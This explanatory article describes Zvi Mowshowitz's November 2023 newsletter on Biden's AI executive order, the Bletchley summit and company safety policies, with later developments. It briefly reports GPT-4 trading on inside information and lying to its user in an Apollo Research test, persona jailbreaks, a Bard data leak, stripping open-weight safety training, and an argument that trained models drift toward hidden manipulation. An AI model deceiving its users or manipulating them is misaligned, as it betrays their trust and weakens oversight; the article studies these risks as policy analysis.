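# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #37: Moving Too Fast": OpenAI's DevDay, the Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order, November 2023

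## The newsletter and the state of AI in early November 2023

"AI #37: Moving Too Fast", published on 9 November 2023, is an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly online newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI). In the ten days before, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI (30 October), the British government had hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (1 and 2 November), and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had held DevDay, its first conference for developers (6 November). Mowshowitz wrote about all three, mostly in separate posts, and readers need those posts to understand the issue fully.

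The newsletter is part of Mowshowitz's blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Its primary version is on Substack, as he explains to new subscribers in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023), and full copies appear elsewhere, including on LessWrong, a forum where people who worry about advanced AI have long debated it. He does little reporting; instead, he reads nearly everything and judges it quickly. The podcasts The Cognitive Revolution (*The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*) and 80,000 Hours (*Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*) have interviewed him at length as a guide to the field.

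### How the roundups work

Mowshowitz uses much the same method every week. He collects news stories, papers and above all Twitter posts, quotes the part that matters, and adds a comment of anywhere from a line to a page. In the previous issue, *AI #36*, he quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who had asked ChatGPT for exercise advice. ChatGPT gave the usual bullet points, then compared a rounded exercise routine to a diversified investment portfolio, with a stated confidence of 85%. McKenzie was surprised, then remembered that he had put a note about his expertise in the program's settings. Mowshowitz comments that you will get what the model predicts you will react well to, which may differ from what you want to hear.

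Mowshowitz files the items under recurring headings, ordered roughly from the useful to the frightening. The first is "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and code. "Mundane utility" is his phrase for everyday usefulness. The next sections cover image generation, deepfakes, tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and jobs. Regulation comes around the middle. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" is near the end, followed by a section for people who are less worried, and the issue closes with jokes. Mowshowitz was still using several of the headings a year later, in *AI #91*.

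The roundups are a lopsided record of opinion, and Mowshowitz is fairly open about how. He says he included responses to the executive order from everyone who reached him through his normal channels. That is a fair rule, but those channels are mostly the Twitter accounts of founders, investors, researchers and policy people. The public had rather different views. In AI #37 he goes through a Morning Consult poll and finds the same pattern as in earlier polls: people expect AI to do them more harm than good, support nearly every rule a pollster offers them, and do not treat the subject as a priority. About 60% of those who had tried the products thought AI could improve their lives, compared with 12% of those who had not. He expected the issue to matter more to voters over time, perhaps so soon that 2024 would be the last US election not centrally about AI.

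### The companion posts

Mowshowitz spread his judgments on the three events over five posts. He spent 31 October reading the executive order, which is a little under 20,000 words long, and published his section-by-section account, *On the Executive Order*, the next day. He left out other people's opinions because he wanted a clean reference to come back to, and put them in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, which LessWrong dates to the evening of 1 November. *On the UK Summit* followed the next week, after he had had time to think about the meeting. In it he goes through the joint declaration paragraph by paragraph and leaves the AI companies' safety policies for another post.

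*On OpenAI Dev Day* (2023) appeared on 9 November, less than two hours before AI #37. Mowshowitz directs readers to it in the contents list of AI #37 with the words "Your top priority." Even with DevDay covered separately, AI #37 is unusually long, as he admits at the top. LessWrong's list for 9 November gives its reading time as 76 minutes, against 15 for the DevDay post. He promises, "and this time I mean it", to be stricter about what he includes. Part of the length comes from his return to the executive order, after an open letter against it and a second wave of comment had arrived since 1 November. His full view of the order is therefore spread across three posts.

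Mowshowitz does not explain the title in the issue. It naturally reads as a reference to the pace of the week's news, but it could equally mean that the industry is moving too fast.

### Mowshowitz's outlook

Mowshowitz likes using AI and wants more of it. In AI #37 he lists small everyday uses, such as working out what somebody meant in a garbled transcript, or finding the year's peak balance in an account for an obscure government form. He had long planned to be excited about having Google's chatbot Bard in his email and documents once it was "a functional piece of software". After DevDay he wrote that he was swamped with work and keen to start building. He is also generally skeptical of regulation. In *Reactions to the Executive Order* he grants that rules tend to ratchet upwards and that they are "strangling much of our civilization", and says he would gladly side with the order's critics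 on almost any other subject.

AI is the exception because of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, as distinct from a catastrophe that humanity survives. Mowshowitz's case in AI #37 is largely economic, and it starts from the best opposing argument, that earlier technology destroyed many jobs but made people richer and created new work, including for the unskilled. He accepts this but denies that it is a law of nature. He argues that it held because free and decent societies were good at economic growth and eventually at war, and most of all because nothing as intelligent as humans existed to compete with them. On his account, AI systems that are more capable than people and can copy themselves would take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Companies and governments that keep slower human minds involved in decisions would fall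 behind those that hand over control. Humans could then end up with nothing that the AIs need, even if nobody wishes them harm.

A more formal version comes from a paper that the economist Tyler Cowen had recommended as a model of some of the risks. In the paper, machines divide their effort between consumer goods and copies of themselves. Humans can observe the efficient division only with noise, so machines that make too many copies gain market share, and they go on gaining it until no machine makes consumer goods at all. Full transparency into the machines is the only thing that prevents this outcome. Mowshowitz carries the idea over to language models. Suppose an answer of a given length T consists of some helpfulness H and some manipulation M:

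T = H + M

The user cannot see the split between H and M, only how helpful the answer seems, P(H, M), and comes back more often when P is high. A model that is bad at manipulation gets the highest P by putting everything into H. But once a little more M raises P by more than the same amount of H would, the mix with the highest P includes some manipulation. Developers train models on human ratings, which measure P, and then copy and build on the versions that score well, so manipulation grows without anyone asking for it.

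Mowshowitz also considers whether people could punish the machines they catch misbehaving. He argues that the punishment would need almost no false positives, because otherwise a machine that responds to incentives would refuse to work at all. Destroying every relative of an offending machine would slow the process down, but it would also select for manipulation that nobody can detect. He concedes that models at the time were not economic agents of this kind and that he is thinking off the cuff.

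The argument depends on the premise that manipulation improves faster than detection. Mowshowitz allows that mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), or some other check that does not depend on the user, could prevent this. He asserts the premise more than he defends it, so the argument is better read as an account of how control could be lost than as a reason to be sure that it will be.

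Mowshowitz is most uncompromising about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Writers in 2023 usually called them "open source". He says that within two days of a release there will be a version that does whatever its user wants, regardless of the developer's safety training, and he knows of no fix. A sceptic of the claim that such models help people make biological weapons had said what sort of study would change her mind, and Mowshowitz sketches one. Randomly assigned groups would try to synthesise a harmless compound about as hard to make as a pathogen, since nobody should allow an experiment in which people try to make a real one. All the groups would have the same budget and time. Half would use an unrestricted version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with help from one of the company's engineers. The other half would have a similar engineer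 but no such model.

The design is sensible. He adds, correctly, that a success would show danger now and later, while a failure would show little about better methods or the next, stronger model, so no result of his experiment could reassure him for long.

Mowshowitz wrote that a full moratorium on AI development "could easily be our only viable option", but he favoured exploring the alternatives first. He also thought governments had done much better that autumn than he or others worried about AI had expected.

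### The models of that week

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and eight months later it was still the leading model and the standard for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Its weaknesses were speed and price, which left room for competitors. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's taskforce on frontier AI, expected a handful of companies to finish training new models in the first half of 2024, and thought these could bring another significant jump in capabilities.

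Anthropic's Claude 2 was behind GPT-4 overall but good with long documents. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Claude 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens. At DevDay, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 with a longer window, but a long window is of limited use if the model overlooks text in the middle of it. A week later, in *AI #38*, Mowshowitz still recommended Claude 2 to anyone filling most of a 100,000-token window. He based this on other people's tests and had run none himself.

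Open-weight models were usually compared with Meta's Llama 2. The Chinese startup 01.AI had just released Yi-34B, which beat Llama 2 "on certain metrics", and planned closed models that it would compare with GPT-4.

Elon Musk's company xAI released its first model, Grok, in the same week. Its selling points were a sense of humour and live access to Twitter, but users had to type a command to get current information, so Mowshowitz concluded that the model was just searching the web. Musk said it had trained for only two months. xAI's own tests placed it above GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free ChatGPT. Mowshowitz guessed "3.4", because newcomers often look good against GPT-3.5 on benchmarks and then disappoint users. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also covered Grok and the DevDay products in its newsletter of 15 November, *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

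None of these models was secure. A friendly hacker extracted private data from Bard less than 24 hours after Google deployed new features for it. Google fixed the hole quickly, but Mowshowitz objected that it had patched one attack without fixing the general weakness. Researchers had also found an automated way to make models drop their restrictions by giving them a persona to play. Claude was unusually vulnerable, although the method failed on requests to promote cannibalism. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had demonstrated GPT-4 trading on inside information in a simulated company and then lying about it to its user, without being told to do either. Critics complained that Apollo had not yet published its methods. Mowshowitz had some sympathy, since it is hard to know how much to conclude without them, but he argued that a single case is enough to prove that a system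 can do something.

The models of 2023 could not reliably act on their own. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems, rather than only replying. In the spring, a program named AutoGPT had caused great excitement by running GPT-4 in a loop, so that the model split a goal into tasks and worked through them in turn. Mowshowitz recalls in *On OpenAI Dev Day* that by November the hype had died and everyone seemed to despair of making agents work with that generation of models. In December 2026 the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

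## Biden's executive order and the dispute over which models it should cover

Most of Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed federal departments to write reports and guidelines, on matters from visas for AI researchers to landlords' use of algorithms. One part applied directly to companies, requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about them. The dispute that followed was mostly about who this requirement would cover and how it might later expand.

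### The definition and the thresholds

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", the legal term in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Such a model has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it predicts parts of its own training material and needs no human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The text gives three examples of the danger:

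- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many possible targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

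Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they secured the training and the finished parameters, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Anyone with a large enough computer cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

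Nobody can tell before training whether a model will help people make weapons, so the duty applied above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The interim figures, which the Commerce Department could change, were 10^26 operations for a model, 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

Engineers estimate the computation C for a language model with N parameters and D training tokens by a rule of thumb:

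C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working backwards to correct the error takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes out just over the line:

6 × 10^12 × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for models in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs often get less than half of a cluster's rated speed, so a month is more realistic. The founder of the image company Playground AI, who wanted to fund lawsuits against the order, put the cluster threshold at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a number very few companies were close to having.

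### What Mowshowitz found in the text

In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz called the reporting requirements for models "the biggest game in the whole document" and the thresholds well chosen. He thought the threshold of 10^26 operations probably covered no existing model, though possibly GPT-4, and would plausibly cover the next generation. One reader objected that this was far too high for a rule that only requires companies to tell the government what they are doing. Mowshowitz answered that a much lower threshold would have been a strategic error because it would have immediately applied beyond the major labs and provoked a worse backlash.

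In AI #37, Mowshowitz argued that the order required companies to report the safety tests they ran but did not require them to run any. He was correcting the journalist Timothy Lee, who seemed to presume that new models now had to pass such tests. Meta, he thought, could technically have complied by sending an email that asked what safety tests were. A developer of open-weight models, when reporting how it protected the weights, could truthfully say that it posted them online. The order's wording fits this reading, because it did not make training or release conditional on running tests or getting good results. Mowshowitz noticed that a company that must disclose bad results may prefer not to look for them. He also expected some pressure to test, because a company with no tests to report would stand out.

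Mowshowitz's one serious complaint was about the definition of AI, which the drafters copied from a 2020 law. It covers any machine that works towards "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings. He asked what happens when a system generates its own objectives, and whether an image generator counts. He also wondered whether the definition was broad enough to cover an automatic toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and judged it better than the government's.

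Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the same complaint from the opposite camp in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. His example was a financial spreadsheet that gave buy and sell advice on a 1981 PC. He traced the mistake to the 2020 law, which handed out research money, a purpose for which a loose definition does little harm. For the reporting duty, the loophole mattered more than the looseness. Thresholds already limited which models were covered, but a dual-use foundation model had to be an "AI model" first, so a system outside the definition of AI would have escaped everything that followed.

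### The open letter

On 3 November a group of investors, founders and academics published a letter to Biden opposing the order, sent by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The signatories included Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Press Herald also lists the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify. Mowshowitz thought the letter a vast improvement on the first reactions to the order, several of which he had called unhinged.

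The signatories argued that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was so broad that it already covered much of the industry, including small companies that could not meet the obligations. They also feared undue restrictions on open-source AI, which they said would reverse a long-standing policy of supporting open software, weaken cybersecurity and leave the field to a few large companies.

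The argument that the order is too broad is stronger than it first looks, because the three dangers it lists are only examples, introduced by "such as". A company could accept all three as grounds for regulation and still not know what else might pose a serious risk to "national economic security". The order also sets no baseline for "substantially lowering the barrier". Sinofsky argued that the internet and even poor language models already do the listed things, and that officials had once used similar language to restrict encryption.

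The thresholds excluded small companies for the time being, but Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, responded, "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, and reporting duties tend to grow. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, adds that startups rarely have anyone whose job is compliance, so even a modest duty costs them proportionally more than Google.

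Martin Casado, the a16z partner who announced the letter, gave the fullest defence of openness a month later, to a Senate forum. Casado (2023), *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, first argues that open code is more secure because many people look for its flaws and somebody fixes them. He adds that universities, which cannot afford to train large models, would lose the means to study them, that a few companies would control what the public can ask and learn, and that slowing down in the US would help China.

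The security argument applies poorly to AI because nobody can read an open-weight model, which is a file of billions of numbers, the way a programmer can read source code. Casado claimed in his statement that recent advances had "solved" this problem of unexplainable models, and the letter to Biden contained the same claim. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later conceded that it was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. The arguments about universities and concentrated power do not depend on this claim.

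Some advocates of openness read the order differently. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani identified six categories of policy that could affect openness and found that the order included provisions from all but licensing, the one they feared most. They noted that no open project had come close to 10^26 operations. They judged the order good news on paper, but said its effect would depend on how the agencies carried it out.

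### The reply

Mowshowitz responds to the complaint that the definition is too broad by asking whether the signatories want to be free to release models that lower the barrier to biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. If not, he asks which part of the definition is too broad. He points out that the letter offers no alternative, and suspects that some signatories would find any definition too broad if it included any models at all.

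This works against someone who wants no rules, but it does not address the vague wording around the three examples. Mowshowitz had praised some of that wording, particularly "could be easily modified to exhibit", and his one reservation was that the definition might be too narrow. He expected that a 13-billion-parameter model could become dangerous, and joked about how many companies would now build 19-billion-parameter models.

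If only large companies could ever show that an advanced model is safe, Mowshowitz argues, society can leave such models to those companies, let everyone build them without showing they are safe, or have nobody build them. He thinks the signatories want to let everyone build them. If the models could cause a catastrophe, he says, the real choice is between leaving them to large companies and having nobody build them, and he has some sympathy for having nobody build them.

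Lee had asked whether developers would have to test a modified open-weight model again. Mowshowitz replies that the original test should already cover every reasonably cheap modification, since anyone who downloads the model can make it. In *Reactions to the Executive Order* he suggests a figure of up to 1% of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is 10^24 operations, far more than anyone needs to train it to stop refusing requests. An open-weight model would therefore have to pass a safety test with its refusals removed and with some further training towards the dangerous task, whereas a closed model can pass because its refusals hold up. He concludes that if no open model above some level of capability can pass, there should be no open models above that level.

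The argument is sound about testing, and the drafters had accepted part of it when they wrote that a model with safeguards can still meet the definition. But it does not settle how dangerous a model with its safeguards removed must be before the government should forbid its release. That depends on how much more help the model offers than a search engine and a textbook, and in 2023 neither side had good measurements of this.

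Ng and Jim Fan of Nvidia preferred to regulate applications. Fan pointed out that a small object detector, a classifier for ethnicity and a gun mounted on a robot dog make a murderous machine. It would need only a tiny fraction of a language model's compute, so no compute threshold would catch it. The example is fair, but Mowshowitz responds that policing the applications of a general model means checking every command it receives, which is much more intrusive than watching a few enormous data centres. For an open-weight model, he says, such checking is impossible. He adds that the government might need to lower the threshold, because training methods improve and the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year.

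### Three stories about regulation

Mowshowitz identifies three stories that critics told about the order, and he calls two of them reasonable. In one, regulation stifles AI as it has stifled other industries. In the other, regulation comes too early because nobody knows what the technology will be like, so governments will lock in mistakes and end up helping incumbents. Cowen's *New laws to regulate AI would be premature* made a similar argument the week of the order. Mowshowitz says that without such worries he would want regulation to move much faster. But he does not think they justify doing nothing, since the same reasoning would rule out every step, even requesting a report.

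The remaining explanation is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. In its strong version, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and perhaps Anthropic, spread fear of extinction as a business plan. Ng came close to this when he called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" in an interview quoted in Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, told Axios in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Critics could point to some evidence. Le recounts that the White House met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and celebrated voluntary commitments from seven large companies in July.

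Mowshowitz rejects the story that large technology companies arranged the order. Bruce Reed, who ran Biden's AI policy, had long been hostile to those companies and was an unlikely agent for them. The story also contradicted what Mowshowitz knew from his own dealings with people who worry about AI, though this is weak evidence for readers who don't know those people. A better reason to doubt the story is that the order's reporting duty fell on the same companies that had supposedly arranged it. Mowshowitz does not deny that companies lobby for favourable rules, or that a law aimed at large firms can end up protecting them, which he says would be no shock. He therefore answers the charge of a plot, but largely leaves open the worry that the order could end up protecting large firms.

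### What happened to the order

In July 2024, the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that Biden had requested. It found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions but recommended that the government keep the option of imposing them. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Sinofsky had warned in 2023 that presidents reverse each other's orders and that companies cannot plan around them.

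In *Reactions*, Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist who welcomed the threshold and cited a Metaculus forecast that it might not affect any model until after 2025. By most outside estimates, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, about a year earlier than forecast. The order had been revoked about a month before that release, although while in force it had also required companies to report training runs they were only planning.

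Meanwhile, compute was becoming a poorer guide to how dangerous a model was. DeepSeek's V3, the open-weight base of the Chinese model that set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training at about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the order's threshold.

Trump next moved against state AI laws. An order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some of the states' federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

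Platformer reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had mocked. Trump put off signing the executive order for these reviews that month. Nonzero's *This Week's TACO* treats the delay as a concession to Silicon Valley, even though participation was voluntary and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. He signed it in June as Order 14409. It asks companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, down from as many as 90 in an earlier draft. Coverage depends on a classified process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, not on the number of operations used to train it.

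The new order's classified test answers the objection that compute is only a stand-in for danger, but developers cannot work out in advance whether a model will meet it, as anyone could with the 10^26 threshold. Techdirt reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework. Ng, who was very critical in 2023, was milder this time, writing in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) that the new order promotes AI development while taking security into account.

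Biden's order required companies to report information but left them free to release what they liked. His successor's order asked for voluntary cooperation, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, under a different law, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. This partly supports the argument that regulation would strangle AI, though the new controls did not grow out of Biden's reporting requirements. It fits poorly with the argument about regulatory capture, since the government acted against one of the companies that capture should have protected.

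In the summer of 2026, Congress was still considering bills. Mowshowitz describes two, both bipartisan, in *AI #179 Part 2*. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and would permanently override state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a model in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. He supports the second but notes that a company can easily afford the fine if the alternative is to stop serving its model. The second bill does not cover open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a file that thousands of people have already copied.

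### Open-weight models in 2026

Nearly the same argument returned in July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and more than a dozen other companies signed an open letter against bans on open models, after news that some officials wanted to limit Chinese ones. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the signatories warn against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. OpenAI and later Google also signed, which does not fit the claim that they were plotting against open source, although Mowshowitz thinks they gave up nothing by signing. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

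Mowshowitz still held that advanced open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, but he conceded that the level of capability at which they become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected". This concession is significant because critics in 2023 had said the danger was exaggerated, and they were largely right about the models of that time. He expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos, which is skilled at cyberattacks, within a year.

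In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on one independent index. As a safeguard, Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the model's training data, which users cannot undo simply by training away refusals. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone who has the missing material can now try to train the model on it.

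### The election forecast

Mowshowitz forecast that 2024 might be the last US election not centrally about AI, and the midterms of November 2026 were the first national test of that forecast. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, while the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well.

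Mowshowitz was right that the issue would matter more to voters, but he overestimated how quickly its importance would grow. 2024 was not the last election of its kind if midterms count, but if he meant only presidential elections, his prediction can't be judged until 2028.

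## The Bletchley Declaration and the companies' safety policies

Biden's order applied only in the United States. Two days after Biden signed it, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park to seek an international agreement. He also invited China. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later.

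### What the countries signed

The signatories defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and included some narrow systems that could cause harm. The definition contains no number, so unlike the executive order's fixed compute threshold, it stays current as the technology advances. But nobody could use it to settle whether a rule applies to a particular model.

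The declaration's signatories named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of danger. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Their strongest warning was that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Under the agenda, countries would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would then develop its own policies in light of them, "collaborating as appropriate". The declaration is not binding. The signatories affirm, resolve and encourage, but none promises to pass a law or stop a model, and they do not mention extinction.

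A group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had just agreed on stronger language, writing that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They asked for mandatory registration of models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies, and for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Mowshowitz called this "the real thing", though he did not know how much influence Yao and Zhang had in Beijing.

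### How Mowshowitz and the organisers judged it

Mowshowitz was willing to call the summit a success because South Korea and France had agreed to host two more. He was also very glad that China had signed the declaration. He wrote that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that governments would get this far.

Mowshowitz was disappointed that the declaration used the word "catastrophic" but left out existential risk. Sunak had spoken openly about extinction before the summit but avoided the subject in his closing speech, presumably to keep everyone on board. When a reporter asked when people should start losing sleep over it, Sunak replied that they should not, because experts disagree. Mowshowitz did not see how disagreement was a reason not to worry, but he agreed with Sunak that governments should act despite the uncertainty.

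Ian Hogarth, whose taskforce became Britain's new AI Safety Institute, claimed four wins: a global consensus that AI poses significant risks, an agreement by leading companies to let governments test their next models before and after release, partnerships on testing with the US and Singapore, and the two further summits. Mowshowitz thought these wins were modest but real, and said he would have made the same speech if he had Hogarth's job.

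The agreement on testing was weaker than Hogarth made it sound. According to Quartz, Sunak also presented it as a deal to vet models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, records that ten countries, the EU and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and agreed that testing should happen before and after release. But no company committed to hand over a model by any date, or to hold back one that tested badly. China did not take part in that session.

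### The critics and the case for a moratorium

ControlAI, a campaign group founded the month before, attacked the declaration for not mentioning extinction. Its staff also opposed the companies' scaling policies, which they saw as permission to keep building stronger models. In *Taking control*, a paper from that October, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had argued that voluntary commitments were the wrong response and proposed a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI takes credit for keeping scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué. The declaration does not endorse them, but it is hard to know whether that was because of ControlAI. The British government had already put "responsible capability scaling" first on its list of good practices for companies.

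Trade unions and civil liberties groups had almost the opposite complaint. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, more than 100 signatories, including the American and British union federations and Amnesty International, objected that big technology companies dominated a closed event and that its agenda favoured speculative risks over harms people already suffer. The AI researcher Gary Marcus also signed, although he called the declaration a first step.

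These are two separate objections. The declaration does cover bias, privacy and fairness, and Mowshowitz denied that attention to extinction takes anything away from those subjects. But this doesn't address the complaint about who attended, since a union could accept everything he says about extinction and still want to take part.

In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, who attended the summit, describes a polite but fundamental disagreement over what the problem was. Mowshowitz observed that declarations like Bletchley's exist to hide such differences.

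The columnist Matthew Syed went furthest, arguing in The Times that the politicians were out of their depth, that their talk of regulators and off switches was delusional, and that only a full moratorium would work. In AI #37 Mowshowitz answers that Syed "may well be right". He asks whether trying lesser measures first would prove that they fail, strengthening the case for stopping, or would let governments fool themselves into thinking they had acted. He expects some of both and prefers to explore the lesser measures.

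This is reasonable if there is plenty of time. But Mowshowitz does not give a date or a test for deciding that the exploring has failed, so someone who shares Syed's fears could fairly reply that it might go on until it is too late.

The idea has since gained support in Britain, though not from its government. A ControlAI author writes in The Spectator Australia that over 100 parliamentarians have backed a statement on extinction risk, and that the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in a single month, one of which discussed an international moratorium. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, presents a ban on superintelligence as a way to protect national sovereignty.

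Each military power would like the others to stop first. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* responds to this difficulty by arguing that the leading powers could lose control of their own weapons in an arms race, which none of them wants. That gives them a reason to negotiate, but not a way to check that a rival has stopped.

### The safety policies

Before the summit, the British government asked seven companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the areas, which range from testing and the security of model weights to labels for AI-generated material. The startup Inflection was a late addition. The other six companies published their policies on 27 October. The same day, officials published 42 practices for comparison, which they called only "a potential list".

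Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the replies against the 42 practices, giving two points for meeting a practice, one for perhaps meeting it and none for failing, for a maximum of 84. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, ranked the same six by his overall impression.

| Company | Share of points, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Soares's final rank |
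|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 6 |

The percentages measure how closely the replies followed the government's list, not whether the list was good enough. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares gives every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, persuaded him to move DeepMind above Microsoft because DeepMind had at least mentioned bioweapons.

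Soares's larger objection was that companies scale up by default. Only the most careful give any conditions for stopping, and those conditions are vague. He wanted no scaling unless a developer could point to a stated reason for it. He also wanted governments to limit compute, monitor chips, and set up panels of independent actuaries to estimate how much danger each company creates, because a company's actions matter more than what it writes down. He asked what the plan was if tests showed that a leading company could not safely continue while smaller groups were close behind.

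Mowshowitz called Soares "the world's toughest crowd" but agreed that the policies were never going to be enough. He too put Anthropic first and OpenAI clearly second, though he thought grading one answer at a time underrated OpenAI. He summarised Amazon's and Microsoft's replies as "that's not my department", and thought Meta and Inflection had politely declined to act responsibly. Unlike Soares, he saw real value in Anthropic's policy as a partial solution, provided the company admitted the gaps and also pushed for government rules.

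That policy was the first responsible scaling policy, a developer's published commitment to match its safety measures to the measured capabilities of its models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the levels for biology laboratories. It put its current models at level 2, drafted rules for level 3, and promised to define level 4 before any model reached level 3. It would test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and the tests were to raise the alarm with a sixfold margin to spare. If D is the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, a model that passes is below D/6, and at the next test it will still be below

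4 × D/6 = 2D/3

which is less than D. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, and Mowshowitz did not trust that assumption.

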